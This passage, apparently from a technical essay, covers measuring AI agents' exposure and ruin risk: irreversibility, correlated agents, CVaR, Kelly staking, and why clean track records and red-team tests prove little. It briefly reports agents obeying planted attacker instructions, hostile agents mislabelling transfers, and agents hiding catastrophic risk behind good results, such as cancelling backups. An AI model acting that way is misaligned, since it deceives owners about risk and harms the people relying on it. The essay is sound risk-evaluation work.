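Even closing a browser tab can fall into different classes, depending on the browser and the page. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into simple forms, closed the tab and reopened it. The unsaved text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text typed into a richer editor.

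Researchers also disagree about what counts as a remedy. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) treats a sent email as irreversible, while *Revisable by Design* calls it compensable because the agent can send a correction. Both can be right, because a correction fixes a wrong meeting time but not a leaked customer list. A useful entry therefore gives the action's class, the resources the remedy would take and the conditions the remedy depends on. The program should recheck those conditions as the run continues. If it doesn't recognise an action, it can assume the worst, as Waghmare and Sufi's classifier does.

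Keeping such detailed entries is practical because most of an agent's steps change nothing. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined three language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Steps that changed something, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, made up 14–18% of the total. For each such step above or below the number in a correct solution, the odds of success fell by 55–96%, depending on the model and the task. For steps that only gathered information, the odds fell by 1–19%.

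The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, one extra or missing change would lower an 80% chance of success to about 14%, while one extra or missing look-up would lower it to 76%.

Some of this difference arises because success on the test depends largely on the final state of a database, so a wrong change counts for more than a wasted look-up. A failed task is also much less serious than ruin. Still, the result suggests that checks should focus on the steps that change something. When Cuadron and colleagues had a simulated customer confirm those steps, the success rate of Qwen3-Thinking on a corrected version of the airline tasks rose from 58.0% to 68.7%.

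### Exposure that exists only across agents

Agents that each stay within their limits can still create a dangerous position together. Mohammadi simulated fifty purchasing agents that worked for the same company. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate a total loss of $250,000. When a price alert prompted many of them to buy at once, their combined exposure exceeded that tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance, even though no agent broke a rule. Exposure stayed within the tolerance with ten agents but reached 48 times the tolerance with a thousand.

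A shared account kept all 300 runs of the fifty agents within the limit by blocking any order that would take the total over it. But only 14% of the purchases in the rush went through, and ordinary orders afterwards had to wait until the budget was renewed. Stopping all agents once actual losses reached the limit worked less well. Losses ended slightly above the limit when they were reported immediately, and at 2.2 times the limit when they were reported late.

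The simulation assumes that agents react to the same event in the same way. Mohammadi also looked for this pattern in recorded test runs, in which agents working on different tasks came across an instruction that attackers had planted. On average, a planted instruction produced the same outside effect in 84% of the runs that shared it.

Agents may also make the same mistake without an attacker. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents that used the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. If the errors of *N* agents have an average correlation of *ρ*, the agents are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, which gives 1.4 for ten agents with a correlation of about 0.68. Ten equal positions chosen by these agents would score 0.10 on the Herfindahl index, which suggests low concentration, even though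 one shared error could damage most of them.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an outcome nobody could foresee causes an error in every forecast. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that two models can agree unusually often just because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. These objections matter less for an exposure record than for deciding whether the models share a flaw, because a surprise that hits every agent at once causes the same loss whatever the reason.

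Correlated behaviour can also be harmless or even useful. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and fair value. What remained was more strongly correlated between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The evidence is weaker than the 21 pairs of models analysed might suggest, because all the pairs come from the same seven models.

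The researchers then let language models trade in a simulated market for one share. When the agents had accurate information, the price moved closer to the true value as they replaced random traders. Their similarity did no harm because they were all correcting the same error. In another version, every agent read eight comments per round claiming that the stated fair value was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of the random traders. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether the agents followed instructions. A simulation also can't show how far agents herd with real money.

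Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied simulations of an economy, a financial market and a social network that had ended in an extreme event. They reran each simulation many times with different sets of actions replaced by safe ones, to estimate how much each action had contributed to the event. In many settings, a few agents accounted for much of the risk. Tang and colleagues also conclude that agents tend to raise or lower risk together, based on a score that is 0 when the agents' contributions cancel out and 1 when they all raise risk or all lower it.

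In the market, average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.35, depending on the model. But ten agents that pushed equally hard in random directions would score about 0.25, so this is weak evidence. The scores in the economy (0.37 to 0.60) and the social network (0.42 to 0.73) are more convincing. Since the researchers analysed only runs that ended badly, their results do not show how often agents move together without causing a disaster.

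A company with many agents therefore needs a combined record as well as one for each agent. The combined record should total the agents' positions and list each agent's model, instructions and information sources, so that the program can also calculate concentration by these.

### Where the record fails

The record can miss an obligation that no connected system contains, such as a discount the agent offered a customer by phone. Trofimov and Novikov had a similar problem with their database copies. An early version skipped large tables, so every shopping cart appeared unchanged. They also first labelled seven cases harmless because the changes were in tables that the copies didn't include. The entry for anything the program has not checked should read "unknown", not zero. Entries also go out of date, and the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's stored history may need rechecking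 before the agent acts on it.

Wrong units can make a large exposure look small. If a program reads a debt of 200,000 dollars as 200,000 cents, it records only 2,000 dollars. In Mohammadi's simulation, when the program recorded possible losses at half their true size, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs without any warning. When it recorded them at four times their true size, only 5% of the proposed spending went through, which someone would soon notice. Regularly comparing the totals with bank or broker statements would catch many such errors. Some losses, such as leaked medical records and an hour without electricity, have no common unit and need separate entries, because any single total would depend on an arbitrary exchange rate between them.

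Misclassifying an action does similar damage. When Mohammadi let a group of hostile agents falsely label final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.

The hardest errors to prevent come from risks that nobody thought to list. Mohammadi's program assumed the company could normally recover about 75% of what it spent on an order. When the event that triggered the rush also cut recovery to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, even though every entry followed the rules and the recorded total was within the limit. A program can't calculate exposure to an event nobody has specified, but it can keep the underlying facts, such as each supplier's location and the software each server runs, so that it can calculate the agent's exposure to a new risk as soon as someone thinks of it.

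## Calculating the chance and size of a ruinous loss

An exposure record shows what an agent has at stake, but not how likely the agent is to lose it. To work that out, a program also needs probabilities for the events that could cause a loss, which it can take from past data, a simulation or an expert's judgement. After each step the agent takes, the program can then calculate how large a bad loss would be and how likely ruin is.

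### The size of a bad loss

Banks and investment funds often summarise their risk with value at risk (VaR). *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines the 95% VaR as the smallest amount such that the loss has at least a 95% chance of being no larger. Suppose an agent's position has a 90% chance of losing nothing this week, a 9% chance of losing $10 and a 1% chance of losing $80. The chance of losing nothing is only 90%, but the chance of losing $10 or less is 99%, so the 95% VaR is $10.

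Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Here those cases are the 1% in which the agent loses $80 and four of the nine percentage points in which it loses $10. The 95% CVaR is therefore

(0.01 × 80 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = $24.

If the rare loss grows from $80 to $200, the VaR stays at $10, while the CVaR doubles to $48. An agent with a VaR limit of $10 could keep increasing the rare loss without breaking the limit. VaR can also change abruptly when the danger has hardly changed. If the chance of losing $100 rises from 4.9% to 5.1%, the VaR jumps from zero to $100, while the CVaR rises only from $98 to $100.

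Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a convenient way to calculate CVaR. For any amount *a*, their formula takes the average excess of the loss over *a* (counting the excess as zero when the loss is smaller), divides it by 0.05 and adds *a*. The CVaR is the lowest result across all values of *a*. In the example, *a* = 0 gives 34, *a* = 10 gives 24 and *a* = 20 gives 32. The minimum is at *a* = 10, which is also the VaR. A program can apply this formula to a list of simulated outcomes without first finding the VaR.

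Their proof assumed that losses vary smoothly, so that any exact amount has zero probability. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the measure to separate outcomes, like those in the example and those that simulations produce. With 1,000 equally likely simulated outcomes, the 95% CVaR is the average of the worst 50.

A company with several agents has a further reason to prefer CVaR. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have:

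- The risk of two positions together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.
- Doubling a position doubles its risk.
- A position that does at least as badly in every case has at least as much risk.
- Adding a sum of cash lowers the risk by that sum.

Adding up agents' separate VaRs can understate their combined risk. Suppose two agents each have a 4% chance of losing $100, independently of each other. Each has a 95% VaR of zero, but the chance that at least one of them loses $100 is 7.8%, so their combined VaR is $100. The 95% CVaR is $80 for each agent and about $103 for the two together, so adding the separate CVaRs gives a safe overestimate of $160.

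The second property may not hold for large positions. An agent that has to sell twice as many shares in a hurry may push the price down further and so lose more than twice as much.

CVaR, however, doesn't depend on how much the agent can afford to lose. A 5% chance of losing $24 has the same 95% CVaR as the first example. An agent with $50 would survive losing $24, but not the $80 loss in the first example. The program should therefore compare each large loss with the agent's capital, as well as averaging the losses.

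### The probability of ruin

The buffer is the amount an agent can lose before it has to stop. If the agent has borrowed money, the buffer is the loss at which the lender would force a sale.

Suppose an agent has a buffer of $100 and repeatedly bets $10 at even odds, with a 55% chance of winning each time. The bets are in its favour, but an early run of losses could still ruin it. The lecture notes *Gambler’s Ruin Problem* find the probability by considering what can happen on the first bet. A short version of the argument starts with *r*, the probability that the agent ever falls $10 below its present level. It can do so at once by losing the first bet. If it wins instead, it has to fall by $10 twice, which has probability *r*². With *p* for the chance of winning a bet and *q* for the chance of losing it, this gives

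*r* = *q* + *p* × *r*².

The solutions are 1 and *q*/*p*, and *r* is *q*/*p* when *p* is greater than *q*. Here *r* is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. To be ruined, the agent has to fall by $10 ten times, so the probability of ruin is *r* to the tenth power, or 13.4%. An agent with no edge (*p* is 50% or less) will certainly go broke if it plays forever.

Most agents do not make identical bets. Iglehart (1968), in *Diffusion Approximations in Collective Risk Theory*, studied insurance companies, whose reserves grow with premiums and shrink with claims of varying size. If the changes are small compared with the reserve, the probability of eventual ruin is approximately

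exp(−2 × drift × buffer / variance).

The drift is the average gain per step. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical step is from that average. With a buffer of 100, a drift of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, the formula gives exp(−2), or 13.5%. This nearly matches the bettor's 13.4% because a $10 bet with a 55% chance of winning gains $1 on average and has a standard deviation of almost $10.

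If the agent doubles every stake, its drift (the expected profit per step) doubles, but its variance quadruples and the probability of ruin rises to 36.8%. A monitor that tracked only expected profit would record this as an improvement.

Eventual ruin may be too distant to matter to someone watching a run of fixed length. Huang, in *STAT253/317 Lecture 25*, derives the probability that a drifting random process reaches a given level by a given time. For a buffer *b*, drift *m*, standard deviation *s* and *T* steps, the probability of ruin is

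exp(−2*mb*/*s*²) × Φ((*mT* − *b*)/(*s*√*T*)) + Φ((−*b* − *mT*)/(*s*√*T*)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. In the example, this comes to 0.9% within 20 steps, 9% within 100 and 12% within 200. Doubling the stakes raises the 20-step figure from 0.9% to 15%, a much sharper increase than in the probability of eventual ruin.

Both formulas assume that the steps are independent, that their odds stay the same and that no single step is large compared with the buffer. The last assumption fails in the cases that matter most for tail risk. For example, an agent that gains $1.70 on 99.5% of its steps and loses $140 on the rest has almost the same drift and standard deviation as the bettor. A single loss in the first 24 steps would ruin it, and the chance of at least one is 11%, but Huang's formula gives only 1.4%. The chance of eventual ruin is more than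 20%, but Iglehart's formula gives about 14%. When a known possible loss is that large, a program should simulate the run instead of relying on the average and the standard deviation.

The calculated chance of ruin is also very sensitive to the drift. After 100 of the bettor's steps, the average gain has a standard error of about $1, as large as the true drift. The data would fit a drift of zero nearly as well, and with zero drift the bettor is certain to be ruined eventually.

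### How much to stake

An agent can reduce its stakes as its money runs down, but it must still decide what fraction of its money to risk each time. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) works out this fraction for a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over an unreliable private wire. Staking everything on every bet would give the gambler the highest average wealth, but the gambler would lose it all on the first wrong message, and so would almost certainly end up broke.

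Kelly instead maximised the long-run growth rate. If the gambler stakes a fraction *f* at even odds, wealth is multiplied by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. The growth rate per bet is

*p* × log(1 + *f*) + *q* × log(1 − *f*),

and it is highest when *f* = *p* − *q*. With a 55% chance of winning, the Kelly fraction is 10%. At other odds, where a winning bet of $1 earns a profit of *r* dollars, the fraction is (*rp* − *q*)/*r*.

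The table shows the result of staking more or less than this. The last column assumes the agent starts with $100 and wins the expected 110 of its 200 bets.

| Share of wealth staked | Average gain per bet | Long-run growth per bet | Wealth after 200 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.4% | $212 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.5% | $272 |
| 20% | 2% | About zero | $97 |
| 30% | 3% | −1.6% | $4 |

At 30%, the agent loses nearly everything even though every bet has a positive expected payoff. A win followed by a loss turns $100 into $130 and then $91, and the extra wins are too few to make up for these losses. The average wealth after 200 bets would still be almost $37,000, because a few lucky runs end with enormous sums. Ranking the strategies in the table by average wealth would therefore put this one first.

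The gambling experiments measured the ratio of bet to balance, and dividing this ratio by the Kelly fraction makes it easier to interpret. If the result is above one, the agent is taking more risk for less growth, and if it is above about two, the agent's wealth tends to shrink. Bets that depend on the same forecast should count as one bet.

The Kelly formula's weak point is that the chance of winning has to be estimated. If the true chance is 52%, the Kelly fraction is 4%, and an agent that stakes 10% loses about 0.1% per bet in the long run. If it staked 5%, half the stake calculated from the mistaken estimate, its money would still grow slowly. Grady and colleagues note that Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on horse races in Hong Kong, staked only part of the Kelly amount because of such errors.

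Kelly's rule suits agents that reinvest their winnings. Kelly contrasted this case with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected payoff, since a loss this week doesn't reduce next week's dollar. An agent that gets a fresh budget for each task is in a similar position if it can't lose more than that budget. Kelly also compared the rule only with others that stake a fixed share of capital each time, and left open whether it beats strategies that adapt to past results.

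### Small risks over many steps

If an agent runs a risk *h* of ruin on each of *n* independent steps, the probability that it fails somewhere along the way is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

A risk of 0.5% per step compounds to 63% over 200 steps. To keep the total at 1%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

The number of steps in this formula should include only those that could cause ruin. The KellyBench agents made between 500 and 1,000 tool calls in a season, and if each call had carried a 0.5% chance of ruin, ruin would have been more than 90% likely. But many of those calls only read data or tested a program, and a penny bet is too small to cause ruin.

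The total risk also depends on whether the steps are independent. If the same hidden fault threatens every step, an agent that survives the first will probably survive the others, and the total risk may be little more than 0.5%. At the other extreme, it could approach 100%. A program can account for this by estimating the risk of each step given that the agent has survived so far, then multiplying the chances of surviving each step. This calculation is valid even when the steps are related.

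An agent that builds up exposure faces a higher risk of ruin at later steps. Suppose the risk per step rises evenly from almost zero at the first step to 1% at the 200th. About 63% of runs would fail by the end, but only 22% would fail in the first 100 steps. More than half of the runs that survived those steps would fail in the next 100. Projecting the failure rate from the first 100 steps onto the rest would therefore predict far too few failures.

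### Why drawdown reacts late

Drawdown is the fall in an account from its highest value so far, divided by that highest value. If an account grows from $100 to $150 and then drops to $120, the drawdown is 20%, even though the agent is still $20 ahead. The maximum drawdown is the largest drawdown during the run.

Drawdown is calculated from the balance alone, without probabilities or forecasts, so it takes little computation and is hard to get wrong. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading systems based on language models, lists drawdown controls among risk management tools, along with stop-loss limits, which close a position after a set loss. These tools work well against slow losses, such as those of an agent that keeps selling below cost.

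Drawdown alarms work less well against a build-up of risk, because drawdown rises only after the agent has started to lose money. The agent that placed thirty orders at constant prices held shares worth three times its capital, but its drawdown was zero. With that leverage, a 6.7% fall in price produces a 20% drawdown, and an 11.1% fall triggers a forced sale if the lender requires capital to be at least 25% of the shares' value. After an alarm at a 20% drawdown, the agent would have to sell before the price fell another 4.4 percentage points, and a 12% overnight drop would trigger the alarm and the forced sale together.

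Uryasev has also worked on conditional drawdown at risk, which averages the worst drawdowns as CVaR averages the worst losses. It can give an earlier warning than ordinary drawdown when calculated over simulated future prices, but not when calculated over the agent's own past.

### A run with rising profits

A hypothetical agent starts with $100,000 and holds a risky asset. Each week, the asset has a 90% chance of gaining 1.5%, a 9% chance of losing 5% and a 1% chance of losing 40%. The agent doubles its holdings every ten weeks, borrowing what it needs without interest, and keeps them constant in between. In each ten-week period, the asset loses 5% in the fifth week and gains 1.5% in each of the others, so the 40% loss never happens.

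The amounts are in thousands of dollars. Each row shows the agent's position just after it sets its holdings for the next ten weeks. The probability of ruin comes from Iglehart's formula.

| Week | Profit so far | Holdings | Leverage | Weekly 95% VaR | Weekly 95% CVaR | Probability of eventual ruin | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 5 | 12 | 0.7% | 0% |
| 10 | 8.5 | 200 | 1.8 | 10 | 24 | 6.7% | 0% |
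| 20 | 25.5 | 400 | 3.2 | 20 | 48 | 21% | 0% |
| 30 | 59.5 | 800 | 5.0 | 40 | 96 | 37% | 0% |

Profit grows faster in each period, and the drawdown is back at zero every time the agent increases its holdings. Meanwhile, the CVaR rises from 12% of the agent's capital to 60%. In week 10, the agent's leverage passes about 1.3, the level that would maximise long-run growth for this asset. From week 20, a single 40% fall in the asset's price would cost the agent more than all its capital.

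### Weaknesses the measures share

The table uses the asset's true odds, which nobody would know in practice. A program that estimated them from the thirty weeks of results would find a standard deviation of about 2% a week instead of the true 4.5%, because the data contain no large fall. It would estimate the agent's CVaR in week 30 at $40,000 instead of $96,000, and its probability of ruin at about 0.01% instead of 37%. Such calm stretches are common, since about three quarters of thirty-week periods contain no 40% fall. More sophisticated statistics can also mislead when data are scarce. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) found that an apparent effect on the shape of a tail shrank thirtyfold when the sample grew from 2,000 prompts to 30,000.

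Underestimating correlations causes a similar error. Suppose an agent holds ten positions against a shared buffer of 100, and each has a drift of 1 and a standard deviation of 10. If they move independently, the probability of ruin is 13.5%, the same as for one such position with the whole buffer to itself. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, the probability is about 70%. Correlations often rise in a crisis because investors who need cash sell whatever they can, which pushes down the prices of unrelated assets together. A program that uses correlations from quiet months will therefore overstate how much the agent is protected by spreading its money. Repeating the calculation with a much higher correlation shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

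All the measures except drawdown also require a choice of horizon. The bettor's probability of ruin was below 1% over 20 steps and 12% over 200, so a short horizon can make almost any position look safe. Checking only the end of the period also understates the risk. With a buffer of 100, a standard deviation of 10 per step and no drift, the agent has a 16% chance of being more than 100 down after 100 steps, but a 32% chance of being 100 down at some point along the way. A lender would not wait to see whether it recovered. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) treats risk over several periods as a separate problem, in which information that arrives along the way can matter.

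A reasonable minimum for the horizon is the time the agent would need to get out of its position. This may be a few minutes for widely traded shares, but for a server contract that the agent can't cancel, it is the time left on the contract.

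## Why a good track record does not show that the risk is small

The agent in the last example made steady profits for thirty weeks while its probability of eventual ruin rose to 37%. A longer record might not have exposed the danger either. Foster and Young (2007) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no skill can have a good chance of matching a skilled manager's results for years by accepting a small risk of losing everything in each period.

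Hedge funds often report their gains and losses to investors but not their holdings. The manager typically receives 20% of any excess return, which is the return above a benchmark such as government bonds or a stock index.

### How to copy a skilled manager

Suppose a skilled manager beats the benchmark by 2% every month. An unskilled manager can keep a $100 fund in the benchmark and match the extra 2% as follows:

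1. The manager picks a fall in the stock market so large that it has about a 1.96% chance of happening within the month.
2. The manager sells 102 contracts, each of which pays the buyer $1 if the market falls that far. The contracts are a form of insurance, and at 1.96 cents each they bring in $2.
3. The fund now holds $102, exactly enough to pay every buyer.
4. If the market does not fall that far, the fund keeps the $102 and has gained 2%. If it does, the fund pays out everything it has.

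The same method works for any excess return. Let *x* be the return factor, which is 1.02 for a gain of 2%. The manager sells contracts that cost 1 − 1/*x* dollars each. Foster and Young assume that stocks earn more on average than safe bonds, so insurance against a fall costs at least as much as it pays out on average. The chance of a payout is then no higher than the price, so the fund survives the period with probability at least 1/*x*. Over many periods, the manager can copy the whole series of returns with probability at least 1 divided by the product of all the return factors.

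A return of 2% a month for 24 months compounds to about 1.61 times the starting value, so the copy succeeds with a probability of at least 1/1.61, or 62%. For 10% a year over ten years, the minimum probability is 38.6%. The copying manager doesn't need to know how the skilled manager makes money. If the contracts sell at their fair price, the surviving funds' gains balance the losses of the funds that collapse, so the strategy earns nothing extra on average.

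Throughout the 24 months, the fund could lose everything it owns in a market crash. Anyone who saw the contracts would know this in the first month, but the returns would show only gains.

The argument holds even if nobody intends to deceive. A manager who sincerely believes that the market won't fall may sell the same contracts and expose investors to the same risk. Foster and Young cite research showing that the returns of many hedge funds resemble those from selling insurance against a fall in stocks, but they note that this doesn't prove the managers did it knowingly. A monitor that looks for signs of deception could miss an agent that has found a risky habit that gives good results.

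### Why a longer trial does not solve the problem

Foster and Young also examined ways of changing managers' pay. If an unskilled manager copies a 10% yearly excess return and has to wait ten years for the bonus, the fund has only a 38.6% chance of surviving that long. But if a fund that started with $100 million survives, it will have grown to about $352 million and the bonus will be $43.3 million, so the expected bonus is still about $16.7 million. Fines don't separate unskilled managers from skilled ones either, since any fine large enough to deter an unskilled manager who cares only about average earnings also deters the skilled ones.

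Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones based on their returns alone. They propose looking at the managers' positions and strategies.

A trial period for an agent has the same weakness. If a company gives an agent a small budget for two years and then a large one, an agent that copies the 2% monthly return passes the trial at least 62% of the time. It may rank above more careful agents because their results include the cost of their precautions.

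An exceptionally good record is still evidence of a real advantage. Foster, Stine and Young (2011) base the test in *A Markov Test for Alpha* on the fact that a fund with no real advantage, and whose value cannot fall below zero, has at most a 5% chance of growing twentyfold relative to the market. Twentyfold growth is therefore statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but a fund beating the market by 2% a month would need more than twelve years to achieve it.

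Ordinary statistics can make a track record look like evidence of skill much too soon. Foster and colleagues described a hypothetical fund that used the insurance method to add 2% to its return every six months. The probability of such results without skill was below 0.00001 under a standard test, but 0.14 under their own.

Even if an agent grows its money twentyfold, this shows only that its average return is good, not that ruin is unlikely. For example, an agent that has a 2% chance of losing everything each month and otherwise gains 5% has an average gain of 2.9% a month. It needs 62 months to grow its money twentyfold and has a 29% chance of surviving that long. If it does, its risk of losing everything in the next month is still 2%.

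A good track record is even weaker evidence when an agent was chosen because it had the best results. Foster and colleagues calculated that the share price of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, had less than a 0.1% chance of doing so well without a real advantage. But if Berkshire was picked as the best of 500 stocks, the corrected figure is 47.5%. A developer who tests 500 agents and keeps the most profitable one needs to make the same correction.

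### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

The comparison holds for any agent that can earn or save a little by accepting a small chance of a large loss. An agent that manages a company's servers could save $200 a month by cancelling the off-site backups. Its monthly reports would look better until a fire destroyed the building and every copy of the company's data.

The exact formula holds only in a market where the manager can sell as much insurance as needed at a fair price. A trading agent with access to options may have such a market, but the server agent doesn't, so its savings don't indicate how likely a fire is. The probability could be much higher or lower than a fair insurance price would imply.

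The agent's owner has two advantages over a hedge fund investor. The owner can read the agent's holdings and commands directly, which is the remedy Foster and Young recommend, and can run the same agent many times, while a fund manager has only one career. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for the change. The paper used small language models and simple events, such as particular words appearing in a text, so the result applies to single answers rather than runs with tools.

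### What runs without a failure prove

If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 runs, this is 4.9%. A company that has seen 300 runs without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but it can't rule out a rate of 0.9%. At that rate, using the agent for 10,000 customers would ruin about 90 of them.

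When no run has failed, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this rule to tests of single answers. Getting no harmful answers to 520 prompts is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.57%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) applies the same rule to whole runs of agents that operate networks, and plans a few hundred runs for each setting to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. One KellyBench season, which is a whole run, cost $2,000. At that price, 300 runs would cost $600,000 and 3,000 would cost $6 million.

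The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent samples of the conditions the agent will face. All 25 runs in KellyBench's main results bet on the same football season, so they provide little evidence of how the agents would do in an unusual one. Similarly, if a company tests a trading agent 300 times on the same year of prices, the agent's decisions may vary between tests, but the market conditions don't. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating repeated attempts at one task as independent trials. It also notes that a reported failure rate of 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't give the number of trials or the rounding rule.

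Testing many situations once each can mislead as well. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. These results are also for single answers, not agent runs, but chance and the wording of instructions can affect an agent's run too.

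### Estimating the tail from near misses

A possible reply is that nobody has to wait for a disaster, because near misses provide information about it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, offers a way to use them. A statistician takes only the losses above a high threshold and measures how far each one exceeds it. Under broad conditions, the distribution of these excesses approaches a known family of curves as the threshold rises. The chance that an excess is larger than *y* is then

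(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*),

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ*, the tail index, sets the shape. If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes exp(−*y*/*σ*). If it is negative, losses have an upper limit, and if it is positive, very large losses are much more common.

Suppose 5% of an agent's runs lose more than $100, and *σ* is $50. The table shows how much the risk of larger losses then depends on the tail index.

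| Tail index | Loss that 1% of runs exceed | Runs that lose more than $600 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | $169 | None, since no loss can exceed $350 |
| 0 | $180 | 1 in 440,000 |
| 0.5 | $224 | 1 in 720 |

The three tails look similar among the losses a test is likely to contain, but they lead to very different estimates of the risk of disaster. Telling them apart requires many large losses. Zhou uses a standard formula in which the standard error of the tail index *ξ* is about (1 + *ξ*) divided by the square root of the number of losses above the threshold. With a threshold of $100, 300 runs would produce only about 15 such losses. An estimate of zero would then have a standard error of about 0.26, so the true value could still be 0.5.

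Lowering the threshold provides more data, but the formula may no longer fit the tail, as *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) explains. If the tail index is 1 or more, the average loss beyond the threshold is infinite, and so is the conditional value at risk.

Zhou tested how reliable such estimates are for language models by scoring the toxicity of single answers from four models. Besides the apparent effect that almost vanished with more data, two other results turned out to be false:

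- The toxicity scores could not exceed 1, and many answers scored close to that limit. This made the tails look heavy, with indices of about 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale without a limit, the estimates for the four models fell to between −0.18 and zero.
- Two models seemed to differ when Zhou looked at the worst 3% of answers, but not at the four other thresholds tested. A researcher who reported only that threshold would have announced a difference that was probably noise.

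Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models' tail indices takes at least 1,570 answers above the threshold from each model, or about 31,400 answers per model if 5% exceed it. The calculation is based on one set of prompts, and Zhou doesn't conclude that extreme value theory is useless for language models. But few companies could afford tens of thousands of long agent runs.

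Build-up also violates an assumption of the basic theorem, which *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states for independent observations from one distribution. The agent in the last section held eight times as much in week 30 as at the start, so the same fall in price would have cost it eight times as much. An estimate based on early losses would therefore understate the probability of large losses later, unless the statistician divided each loss by the size of the position at the time.

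Some dangers also have no near misses. In that agent's thirty weeks, the asset lost 5% three times and never lost more, so extrapolating from those losses would not reveal the risk of a 40% fall. The fund that copies a skilled manager has only gains until it loses everything. In both cases, the evidence of the risk is in the position held rather than in past losses.

### Forecasting rare answers

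*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use extreme value theory when a test contains no failures. The method estimates the probability that each question leads to a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. Two questions may both get harmless answers when the probability of a bad one was one in a million for the first and one in fifty for the second, which makes the second a near miss.

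The Gumbel-tail method converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with the risk. It plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score higher. If the points lie close to a straight line, the method extends the line to rarer questions. Suppose the riskiest question in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, so the forecast is 0.2% for the riskiest in ten thousand and 1.7% for the riskiest in a hundred thousand.

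In the main tests, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 questions about dangerous substances to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 such questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and underestimated it 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time. Forecasts for 90,000 questions based on 900 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

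The average error was about a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands on average, which is a serious weakness for a method meant to catch disasters.

These tests mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question, but they did not test runs in which an agent uses tools. Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, and they assumed that the later questions would resemble the earlier ones.

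For an agent, a similar score could measure how close each run came to forced closure of the agent's position. A run that came within 2% of forced closure would then count as a near miss even if it ended with a profit. This score would take into account the agent's position as well as its result, but a forecast based on it would still depend on whether the test included the conditions that cause the worst runs.

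### Training a model so that its failures are easier to forecast

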